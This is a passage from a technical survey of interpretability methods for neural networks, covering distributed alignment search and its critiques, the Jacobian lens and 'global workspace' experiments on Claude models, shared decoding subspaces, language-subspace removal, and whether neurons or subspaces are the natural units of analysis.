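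### Waking a dormant direction

Steele and colleagues describe their learned subspace as "on-manifold", meaning that exchanges keep the model close to states it normally enters. The DAS loss does not require this. In the four-unit network, for example, an exchange along a mixture of the unused copy and the dormant unit reversed the choice by creating a state that the network never otherwise enters.

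Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. They used *indirect object identification*, a task in which the model should complete a sentence like "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Ann". Earlier research had mapped much of the mechanism. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to find the other name. The MLP of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes little to the task.

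Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the hidden units of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Copying the signal along either direction from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should make the model prefer the repeated name. They subtracted the wrong name's score from the right name's and measured how far this difference fell, as a percentage of its original value. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong one.

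| What they exchanged | Score difference falls by | Model gives the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, part inside the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP, all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, part outside the null space | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, part inside the null space | 13.9% | 0.4% |
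| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a residual stream of 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect downstream. Makelov and colleagues applied both checks from the four-unit network to this MLP. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in this null space eliminated most of the effect, and exchanging all the hidden units at once slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name.

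The part in the null space varied clearly with the order of the names, while the part that could affect the output hardly varied with it. So the difference between the runs came from the null-space part and affected the output through the other part. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and could still find a direction in its hidden units, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction therefore does not depend on anything the MLP has learned.

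The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. Since every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, they defined its null space as the directions that have no effect on the three main name-copying heads. The learned direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. There is more reason to trust this direction than one in an MLP, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through the residual stream. No signal can therefore bypass the exchange, whereas a signal can easily bypass an MLP.

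Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. When one component writes a feature into the residual stream and a later one reads it, any MLP in between also receives the feature. The MLP's hidden activations therefore probably vary with the feature along some direction in the null space of its output weights. Those weights can write in almost any direction, so some other combination of hidden units can imitate the feature. An exchange can combine these two directions. By this argument, nearly every MLP between the two components contains a subspace that appears to carry the feature, though it would be surprising if all of them helped carry it.

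They acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and have opposite effects, which normally cancel. Exchanging one of them would then reveal a real contribution that exchanging the whole MLP hides. Their tests cannot exclude this for a particular layer. They consider it unlikely, partly because the same thing happens with random weights.

### The reply

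Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is geometric. States vary as inputs vary, and nothing prevents that variation from including directions that don't affect the next layer. An accurate description of how a network represents something may therefore include such directions, and removing them can make the description less accurate. They also argue that if exchanging a subspace changes the output, interpretability methods should be able to discover this fact about the network. They would regard well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure".

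They support this with the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, whose state is (x, 0, x) and whose output is 2h₂ + h₃. Everyone agrees that unit 3 is the mediator. Copying its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part of unit 3's direction that lies in the readout's null space leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an exchange using this vector gives an output of only 1.8, so the check would reject the true mediator.

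That result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length one to widen the gap, but rescaling closes the gap and returns the output to 5. Even with rescaling, though, the check is no better in this network. The output is a single number, so the readout is the only direction orthogonal to the null space. Removing the null-space part and rescaling therefore turns every direction that affects the output into the readout, and all of them pass, including the supposed fake. In GPT-2's MLP, 768 dimensions are orthogonal to the null space, and there the check can distinguish between directions. A direction along the actual difference between two runs would also pass the check, to a first approximation, however much of that difference lies in the null space. The toy network is therefore a weak argument against what Makelov and colleagues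 did in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument about the evidence. They say an accuracy of 4.2% looks like a failed search, because the model solves 92% of the examples and they often get about 85% elsewhere. When they repeated the experiment, they got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so accuracy alone would have been enough to reject the MLP. They also object to the percentage measure, because a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the score difference without changing the model's behaviour.

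Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal. Three components that each lower the difference by 47% would together reverse the answer, but each would look irrelevant if measured by accuracy. Both points seem right, which is a reason to report both measures.

The second experiment of Makelov and colleagues is more open to criticism. For each pair of facts, they trained a new direction to make a larger model, GPT-2 XL, complete a sentence about one landmark with the location of another. Wu and colleagues reply that this tests only the hypothesis "the answer is whatever the source's answer was", which fits any model. Makelov and colleagues also trained and tested each direction on the same pair, so it could be specific to that pair.

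Exchanging all the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP gives the most direct evidence on whether that MLP normally supplies GPT-2 with the order of the names, since it transfers everything the MLP computes, in whatever form. The exchange did not move the answer in the expected direction at all. The reply mostly disputes what to call a subspace that can change the answer but has no net effect in ordinary runs. Such a subspace may well be worth knowing about, for example for editing the model, but it is not a choice subspace in the sense of carrying the information that the decision depends on.

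### Maps that do the computing themselves

DAS uses only rotations of the state, though the theory behind it would allow any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing any invertible map is too permissive, because one can then match any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. The proof needs only mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different states and that some state leads to each possible output.

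If every input has its own state, an invertible map can relabel the states so that one group of coordinates holds whatever variable the algorithm uses. Exchanging those coordinates between runs then creates a new combination, which the map can assign to any state that produces the algorithm's answer. Because the map can do this separately for each combination, it acts as a lookup table, and the perfect score reflects its flexibility rather than the network's computation.

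Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with trained maps. On indirect object identification, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in language models with random weights. They also worked in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Geiger and colleagues had found an advantage for the first layer in the task of comparing pairs of objects, but it disappeared with more powerful maps.

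According to Sutter and colleagues, restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem. A rotation cannot treat each combination separately, because the same directions apply to all inputs. But linearity does not guarantee that the network itself uses the subspace. When Geiger and colleagues ran ordinary DAS on untrained networks, they could not raise the score in small networks, but they could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Makelov and colleagues got an effect from an MLP with random weights using a single linear direction. So it helps to keep k small relative to the state, to test on new inputs with different wording, and to run the same search on a random network.

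A linear map can only approximate a variable that follows a curve, as the decision did in the monkey recordings of Genkin and colleagues. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in return for accuracy. One of their results may help, since the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as the Pythia models trained. How simple a successful map can be may then be more informative about a network than whether one exists.

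### When a part does more than the whole

Exchanging even a single linear direction can have a larger effect than exchanging the whole state that contains it. In an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, exchanging the direction they consider faithful lowered the score difference by 140.7%, while exchanging the whole state at the same place lowered it by 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen.

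Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two states, and let w be the gradient of the output, here the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. To first order, exchanging the subspace P changes the output by

w · P PᵀΔ

If we divide the state space into perpendicular subspaces, the parts of Δ in them add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of exchanging the whole state. The effect of one part can exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others is negative. In the four-unit network, for example, exchanging the whole state had an effect of 2, while exchanging only the best direction had an effect of 4.16.

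For one pair of inputs, the effect e(d) of a single direction can take any value in the range

½(w · Δ − ‖w‖‖Δ‖) ≤ e(d) ≤ ½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

For many pairs, the average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ). The range then runs from the smallest eigenvalue of M to the largest, and the whole-state effect is the sum of all of them. If all pairs share one readout direction, at an angle θ to the average change in state, the upper limit is simple:

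largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 when the two directions coincide. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees between them just before the output, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. The best direction lies halfway between the average change and the readout. Exchanging the component along this direction moves the state further towards the readout than the input did, and exchanging everything else would move it back by the difference.

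The usual DAS loss favours such directions. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the model gives the new answer a probability of 1, so until then a larger effect lowers the loss, even if it exceeds what the source input itself would produce.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models. Exchanging the whole state at the last position of the last layer, just before the output, has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, so the reference at that point is known without training. On a task with short film reviews, exchanging a direction trained with cross-entropy moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as exchanging the whole state in six small models. Over all tasks, the median ratio was between 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model.

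They then changed only the objective, training DAS from the same starting directions to minimise the squared difference between the direction's effect and the effect of replacing the input. The direction's effect was then a median of 3.0% from this target, so most of the excess had come from the original objective.

Inside the network, exchanging the direction learned by cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than exchanging the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places compared. At the verb of a film review, at layer 10 of a small Qwen model, exchanging the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 of the total effect, while exchanging the learned direction moved it by 0.86. Holding the later attention patterns fixed removed 89% of the learned direction's effect. The direction worked mainly by making the last token attend more to the verb, which the whole-state exchange hardly did. At 4,300 places,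 exchanging the learned direction had a detectable positive effect, though usually a small one, and exchanging the whole state did not.

The training target also matters here. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction at one of these places to match the effect of replacing the whole input, and exchanging that direction still had a larger effect than exchanging the whole state there. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of exchanging the whole state at that place.

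### Reporting a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check in three steps for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of a whole-state exchange at the same place. Also measure how much that place adds when one exchanges it together with one other region of the sentence in the same layer, and use the larger of the two.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose and do not count it as stronger evidence about the place.
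3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

They also advise repeating the exchange with attention fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention. The whole check takes at most five runs of the model per pair of inputs.

This also bears on published rankings. CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating features, scores each method by the size of its effects. DAS leads, with a median score two to three times that of the whole-state exchange. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to the excess, not to DAS finding better places. Benchmarks based on accuracy can hide the excess, because once an exchange changes every answer, a stronger one cannot score any higher.

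Exchanging the whole state at the same token as a reference would make Steele and colleagues' flip rates easier to interpret, because it would show how much of the selection normally passes through that token. They trained their subspaces to maximise the probability of the new colour, which rewards larger effects, and compared them with random directions and the difference of means. They also report that their hand-built exchanges at a single position failed where the learned subspace succeeded.

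The check measures the size of an effect, so it cannot identify the mediator. If every pair changes the state along one line, exchanging along either the difference of means or the gradient of the output has the same effect, to first order, as exchanging the whole state, even when the two directions are 80 degrees apart. Inside the networks, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that exchanging along these two directions had 0.88 and 0.93 times the effect of exchanging the whole state, while exchanging along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. An effect of the right size is therefore no reason to accept one of the first two directions and reject the other.

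A whole-state exchange is also the wrong reference when the hypothesis predicts an answer that neither run produces. In the "p and q" network, if only q is true in the base and only p is true in the source, both runs output "false", and so does a whole-state exchange, but importing V₁ alone should produce "true". Pairs like this make a stricter test, because a subspace cannot pass by importing the source's answer. Steele and colleagues used such pairs in their prompts with mismatched colours, where the correct output was the painting's colour in the base prompt, which differed from both the colour in the source and the one the base run would otherwise have produced.

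## Starting from a role and searching for where it is carried

Distributed alignment search starts from one variable in a program. Researchers can also start from a broader role, such as making information available for reasoning, and search the network for whatever plays that role. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

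They took the role from *global workspace theory*, an account of human consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised brain processes run separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences. It defines the role by five functional properties:

- *Verbal report*: the model can put the information into words when asked.
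- *Directed modulation*: the model can bring the information up, or hold it, when instructed to.
- *Internal reasoning*: the model uses the information for intermediate steps that it does not write down.
- *Flexible generalisation*: many different operations can use the same representation.
- *Selectivity*: only a small part of what the model represents has this status, and routine processing does not depend on it.

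The researchers selected representations by the first property alone and then tested them for the other four.

### The Jacobian lens

To find representations that the model can put into words, Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions that make it more likely to say a given word, now or later. A small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t alters the final layer at that position and at every later position t′. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this effect to first order. The *Jacobian lens* averages the matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

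J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J_ℓ by W_U, the matrix that converts final states into token scores, gives one *lens vector* for each token in the vocabulary. To read a state, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The top tokens are the words that the state, on average across contexts, disposes the model to say. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the result as an expectation over the model's future outputs. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word.

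The lens averages a direction's effects over contexts, so it can miss a direction whose effects cancel out. If a direction raises the score of "ant" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it, even though it changes the score in every context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those along which a small change grows in a consistent way as it passes through the model. The lens might miss a direction that means "take the first option", because that direction promotes a different word in each prompt.

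In the four-unit network, the lens vector for the output would be the readout, (1, 0, 2, 0). Unlike the smallest perfect probe, it gives no weight to the unused copy of the choice. But four-fifths of its squared length lies along the dormant unit, so when an exchange along this vector changes the output by 2, 1.6 of that comes through the dormant unit. The lens avoids a common error of probes, but interventions along its vectors can still act through directions that ordinary runs hardly use.

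### A role without a subspace of its own

A language model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so the lens vectors may span the entire stream, and their span would then not distinguish the workspace from anything else. Gurnee and colleagues instead define the *J-space* as the set of states that are non-negative weighted sums of k lens vectors, where k is small, usually at most 25.

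A plane with three lens vectors shows why this set is not a subspace:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Together the vectors span the plane. With k = 1, the J-space consists of three half-lines that start at the origin. It is not a subspace, because a subspace would also contain v₁ + v₂ = (0.5, 0.87) and −v₁, and neither lies on any of the half-lines. With k = 2, the allowed combinations fill the whole plane, so the definition excludes states only if k is small. In a space of thousands of dimensions, combinations of 25 vectors exclude almost every state.

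The researchers therefore measure how much of a state a sparse combination can reproduce. In the middle layers, the best combination explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random vectors did. Most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

A role can thus be localised without having its own subspace. At any one position, about 25 lens vectors are active above chance and span an ordinary subspace, but the active vectors may differ at another position. For a choice between two fixed options with one-word names, the two lens vectors define a plane that is a candidate choice subspace, though no single plane carries the whole role.

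The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory inspired the search, also describe the J-space as "not even a linear subspace" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. They contrast it with the dedicated workspace neurons that their theory predicts in the brain.

### Swapping one concept for another

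To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers write the part of the state in the plane of the two lens vectors as a v_spider + b v_ant. They then swap a and b and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If a is 3 and b is 0.5, that part becomes 0.5 v_spider + 3 v_ant. Unlike the exchanges in the previous section, this swap needs only one run of the model. In the example about webs, the swap changed the top answer from 8 to 6.

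On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the researchers swapped the unstated intermediate concept for a random one from the same category. The answer matching the new concept became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The lens vector for "ant" might already contain some of the answer, "6". If so, swapping the concepts and swapping the answers should work at the same depth, but swapping the concepts took effect a median of about 17% earlier. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and considers this explanation unlikely, though the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he examined.

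A successful swap also doesn't show that the model normally relies on the lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a vector for each concept without using the lens, by subtracting an overall average state from the average state for prompts about that concept. They split this vector into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped each part separately, both on two-step questions and on the simpler task of thinking of a sport or country and then naming it.

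| What they swapped | Named item: target reaches the top five | Two-step question: target answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The results for named items are less impressive than they look. The lens vector for "rugby" is the direction that most raises the score of "rugby" on average, so removing that direction should leave a remainder with little effect on whether the model says "rugby". In the four-unit network, the difference between average states points along (1, 1, 0, 0). Its part along the readout is (0.2, 0, 0.4, 0), and the remainder, (0.8, 1, −0.4, 0), cannot change the output. The researchers also scaled both parts to the same size in this task, although the J-space part normally holds only 6–7% of the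 concept vector's variance. The comparison therefore shows which part has more effect at equal size, not which part contributes more in ordinary runs.

The two-step questions provide better evidence. The lens vector for "ant" was selected for its effect on the word "ant", but the answer is "6". The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variance but had most of the effect. The remainder lost most of its effect when the J-space coordinates could not change, so it seems to have worked mainly by altering the J-space in later layers.

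To test flexible generalisation, the researchers applied the same swap to different questions about a concept, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling its strength raised this to 101 trials (53%). As with the excess effects of learned directions, however, a stronger swap is not better evidence about ordinary runs. Failures were most common where the original concept was weakly active, especially with number words.

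One example resembles the choice tasks used in animal experiments. The prompt listed a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and stated whether the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to repeat its last choice or switch. Before it answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these strategies reversed the answer in both directions. The model answered only "A" or "B", so the swap did not simply insert the word it then said.

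### Present in every task, used in some

The test of selectivity used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in every task. After the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model named French as the passage's language. When asked for an author who wrote in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted it. A direction can therefore mediate the model's output in some tasks but not others, so a claim about what it does has to specify the task.

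In a second test, with eleven passages, the model had to track the number of characters in a line. When it only had to continue the text and break the line at the right column, number words were essentially absent from the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the count, number words appeared, and the same swap changed an answer of 46 to 65. The model apparently holds the count in at least two forms. Steele and colleagues similarly found that a model represents a colour in one subspace when it reports the colour and in another when it applies a rule.

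Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position, they removed the state's projection onto the ten most active lens vectors, sparing any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens. The heaviest version of this suppression reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. It barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text, but performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku model. Anthropic's public summary says Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

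That wording is stronger than the experiment supports, because some tasks may tolerate damage better than others. A model can give the right answer to a multiple-choice question much less probability and still rank it first, whereas a sonnet gives it hundreds of chances to make a mistake. Random directions are again a weak control. A comparison within one set of maths problems is more helpful. Suppression hurt performance much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This fits the idea that the J-space holds unwritten steps, though writing also gives a model more chances to recover from a mistake.

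### Limits and objections

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it lists them without showing how they relate. It would list "dog", "man" and "bite" whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that they cannot interpret some readings. They do not know whether the first third of the model lacks such content or the lens fails to detect it, and they cannot predict which new tasks will need the J-space. They regard the J-space as an approximation to the model's true workspace.

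Dehaene and Naccache initially objected that the paper had not shown *ignition*, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They also thought 25 active items was a lot compared with human working memory. Anthropic's team responded with new experiments. They fed the model mixtures of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers the model's internal state varied with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the model it settled sharply on one country or the other. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to a limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble those of humans.

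Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who research AI consciousness, are convinced that some representations are especially accessible, but not that these form a single unified system. They also question a comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that the next layer's MLP amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but did not similarly amplify the output directions of single neurons. They argue that a method that searches for directions with large effects on the output should be expected to find ones with large effects inside the model too. A fairer comparison would use directions that affect the final layer just as strongly but do not correspond to words.

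The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more general objection, summarised in the newsletter *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, that the paper keeps only those requirements for a workspace that naturally accompany reportability. If so, finding the other four properties is less surprising than it seems. The line-length experiment partly answers this objection, because the model used information that the lens could not read. The objection has more force for reasoning and flexible use. Nanda uses a similar argument to explain why the lens works. If many parts of a model need to read a concept, it makes sense to store it in a consistent direction, and some of those parts will be involved in saying it.

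Results from other models are mixed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the method to models that pass the state through the same layers repeatedly. In one of these models, the name of a passage's language was easier to read when the task required it. In a version fine-tuned for reasoning, it was equally readable whether or not the task required it, so further training can change one of the properties that define the role. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. This supports the between-network reading if one ignores rotations when matching states, but the directions for a particular choice may still differ, as with the multilingual models.

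### A subspace shared across tasks

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DecodeShare*, start from a role closer to choosing, which is deciding on the next token regardless of the task. They also expect a linear subspace to carry this role. A language model first processes the prompt (*prefill*) and then generates its answer one token at a time (*decoding*). Shao and colleagues argue that directions estimated during prefill may miss the states in which the model makes its decisions.

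They therefore collected states during decoding on several tasks and kept the directions that the tasks consistently shared. They found more of these than in permuted or scrambled data, but the shared directions made up only about 2–3% of the layer's width. In a state with 4,096 entries, that would be about 80 to 120 dimensions, still far more than a single choice direction.

Removing this subspace during decoding consistently lowered accuracy. Removing control subspaces with the same number of dimensions, or with similar energy (roughly, how much of the state they contain), left accuracy near normal. The small effect of these controls is informative because control edits can have large effects. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of claims about how models explain themselves, control edits to Qwen3-8B often had 13 to 54 times the effect of removing the direction under study, although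 the control edits were at most 3.5 times as large.

When Shao and colleagues estimated a subspace of the same size during prefill and removed it during decoding, the removal also had little effect. This suggests that a subspace found while a model reads a question may not play the same role while the model answers.

In the leave-one-task-out test, the researchers estimated the subspace without one of the tasks, then removed that subspace while the model performed the omitted task. Accuracy still fell, both when the model wrote its own answer and when the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed candidate answers. The second result makes it unlikely that accuracy fell only because the model's written answers were unreadable.

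These results do not show whether the subspace has a role in decisions or whether disrupting it causes general damage. If the model needs a subspace to produce any coherent text, every task will share it, including the one left out. The search favours such a subspace because it looks for what tasks have in common, whereas the content of a decision differs from question to question. The subspace could therefore be a weak point like the one that may explain the date experiment of Fadnavis and colleagues. A finding by Shao and colleagues slightly favours this interpretation. Common steering vectors overlap with the shared subspace, and removing the overlap can make their effects less sensitive to the prompt's template, so some of what the tasks share may concern the prompt's format.

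As with the date subspace, exchanging contents between runs would be a better test than removal. Replacing the shared subspace's contents with those from a run that ends in D should change an answer of B to D if the subspace carries the decision, but leave it at B if the subspace only keeps generation working. Removal could lower accuracy to chance in either case.

### When removal raises accuracy

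A rise in accuracy can be just as misleading. Some researchers suspect that language-specific activity in a model's middle layers interferes with reasoning, so suppressing it should help the model solve problems in languages other than English. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar et al., 2026) tested this with 250 maths problems in eleven languages. It estimated a language subspace by averaging a model's states for each language over translations of other maths problems, then finding the main directions in which these averages differed.

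The table converts their percentages for Qwen2.5-7B into numbers of answers, out of 2,750.

| Intervention | Correct | Correct and in the right language | Correct but in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,727 | 1,722 | 5 |
| Half of the part in a ten-dimensional subspace removed | 1,808 | 1,480 | 328 |
| All of the part along one direction removed | 1,773 | 1,766 | 7 |

The first intervention gave the highest accuracy of the 37 tried, with 81 more correct answers than the unaltered model. But it gave 323 more correct answers in the wrong language and 242 fewer in the right one. Judged by accuracy alone, it would have seemed to confirm that the subspace interferes with reasoning. Removing one direction gave 44 more correct answers in the right language, a gain of 1.6 percentage points, which is modest for the best of 37 attempts by that measure.

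Punglia and colleagues produced a similar trade-off without changing the model's state. They kept each problem in its original language but wrote the worked examples and the answer cue in English or Chinese. With Chinese examples and cues, Qwen2.5's accuracy on the other nine languages rose by 3.4 points, but the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. The higher accuracy after removal may therefore come from switching to a language in which the model does better, rather than from removing interference. But accuracy can also rise without a switch. When they gave another model, GLM-Z1, English examples and told it to answer in the problem's language, its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.6% and it answered in the right language slightly more often.

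The subspace did not contain all the information about language either. After its complete removal, probes trained on the altered states still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. Probes trained before the removal did much worse in three of the four models, with accuracies of 24% to 36% in the layers the researchers singled out. Someone who tested only those earlier probes could have concluded that the removal had erased nearly all the information about language.

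### Neurons or subspaces

All these searches assume that directions are the right parts to look for. Two works from October 2026 reach different conclusions about whether individual neurons would work equally well. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use *double dissociation*, a standard of evidence from neuroscience in which damage to one part impairs only the first function and damage to another part impairs only the second. Suppressing the J-space produced only half of this pattern.

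Saha and colleagues transform a network's state h into z = Qh and train the matrix Q so that one block of z suffices for task A and another for task B. A third block holds everything else. They compare permutations, which only sort the neurons into groups, with orthogonal matrices and general invertible ones. If Q can be any invertible matrix, "the subspace" for a task is ambiguous, as the choice direction was in the sheared network.

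They trained recurrent networks on several tasks and analysed two that need different computations. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. The next table gives a score that is higher when each removal damages only its own task. The two kinds of network differ in their activation function, which turns a unit's input into its activity.

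| How they divided the state | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, grouped by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing groups of neurons did not separate the tasks at all. A trained permutation reached only 0.08, but subspaces separated the tasks fairly well. Less restricted matrices also give the search more freedom, so a comparison with untrained networks would help show how much of the improvement reflects what the networks learned.

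The evidence from larger models is weaker. The paper's abstract states that removing subspaces dissociates content from style in vision models, and syntax from semantics in language models. Its methods section instead describes a test of whether neighbouring states within a subspace share the right property. That test shows what the subspaces encode, but not whether the models use them separately.

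In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He reconsiders famous neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and attributes much of the apparent disorder in one early vision model to its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, though he warns that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

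The two positions are largely compatible. Cammarata mainly asks what neurons respond to, while Saha and colleagues test what fails when they are removed. A neuron that responds only to boats is easy to interpret, but if a model relies on it for both history questions and crosswords, removing it will impair both. An MLP neuron's output weights also define a direction in the residual stream, so a small subspace may turn out to be spanned by the output directions of a few interpretable neurons.

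The choice between rival subspaces depends partly on which parts of a network are the natural ones. In the four-unit network, we needed a reason to prefer the original axes before calling unit 1 the mediator, and we have one if networks compute with individual neurons. That reason is much weaker in the tanh networks, because removing groups of neurons separated nothing and rotated axes did better.
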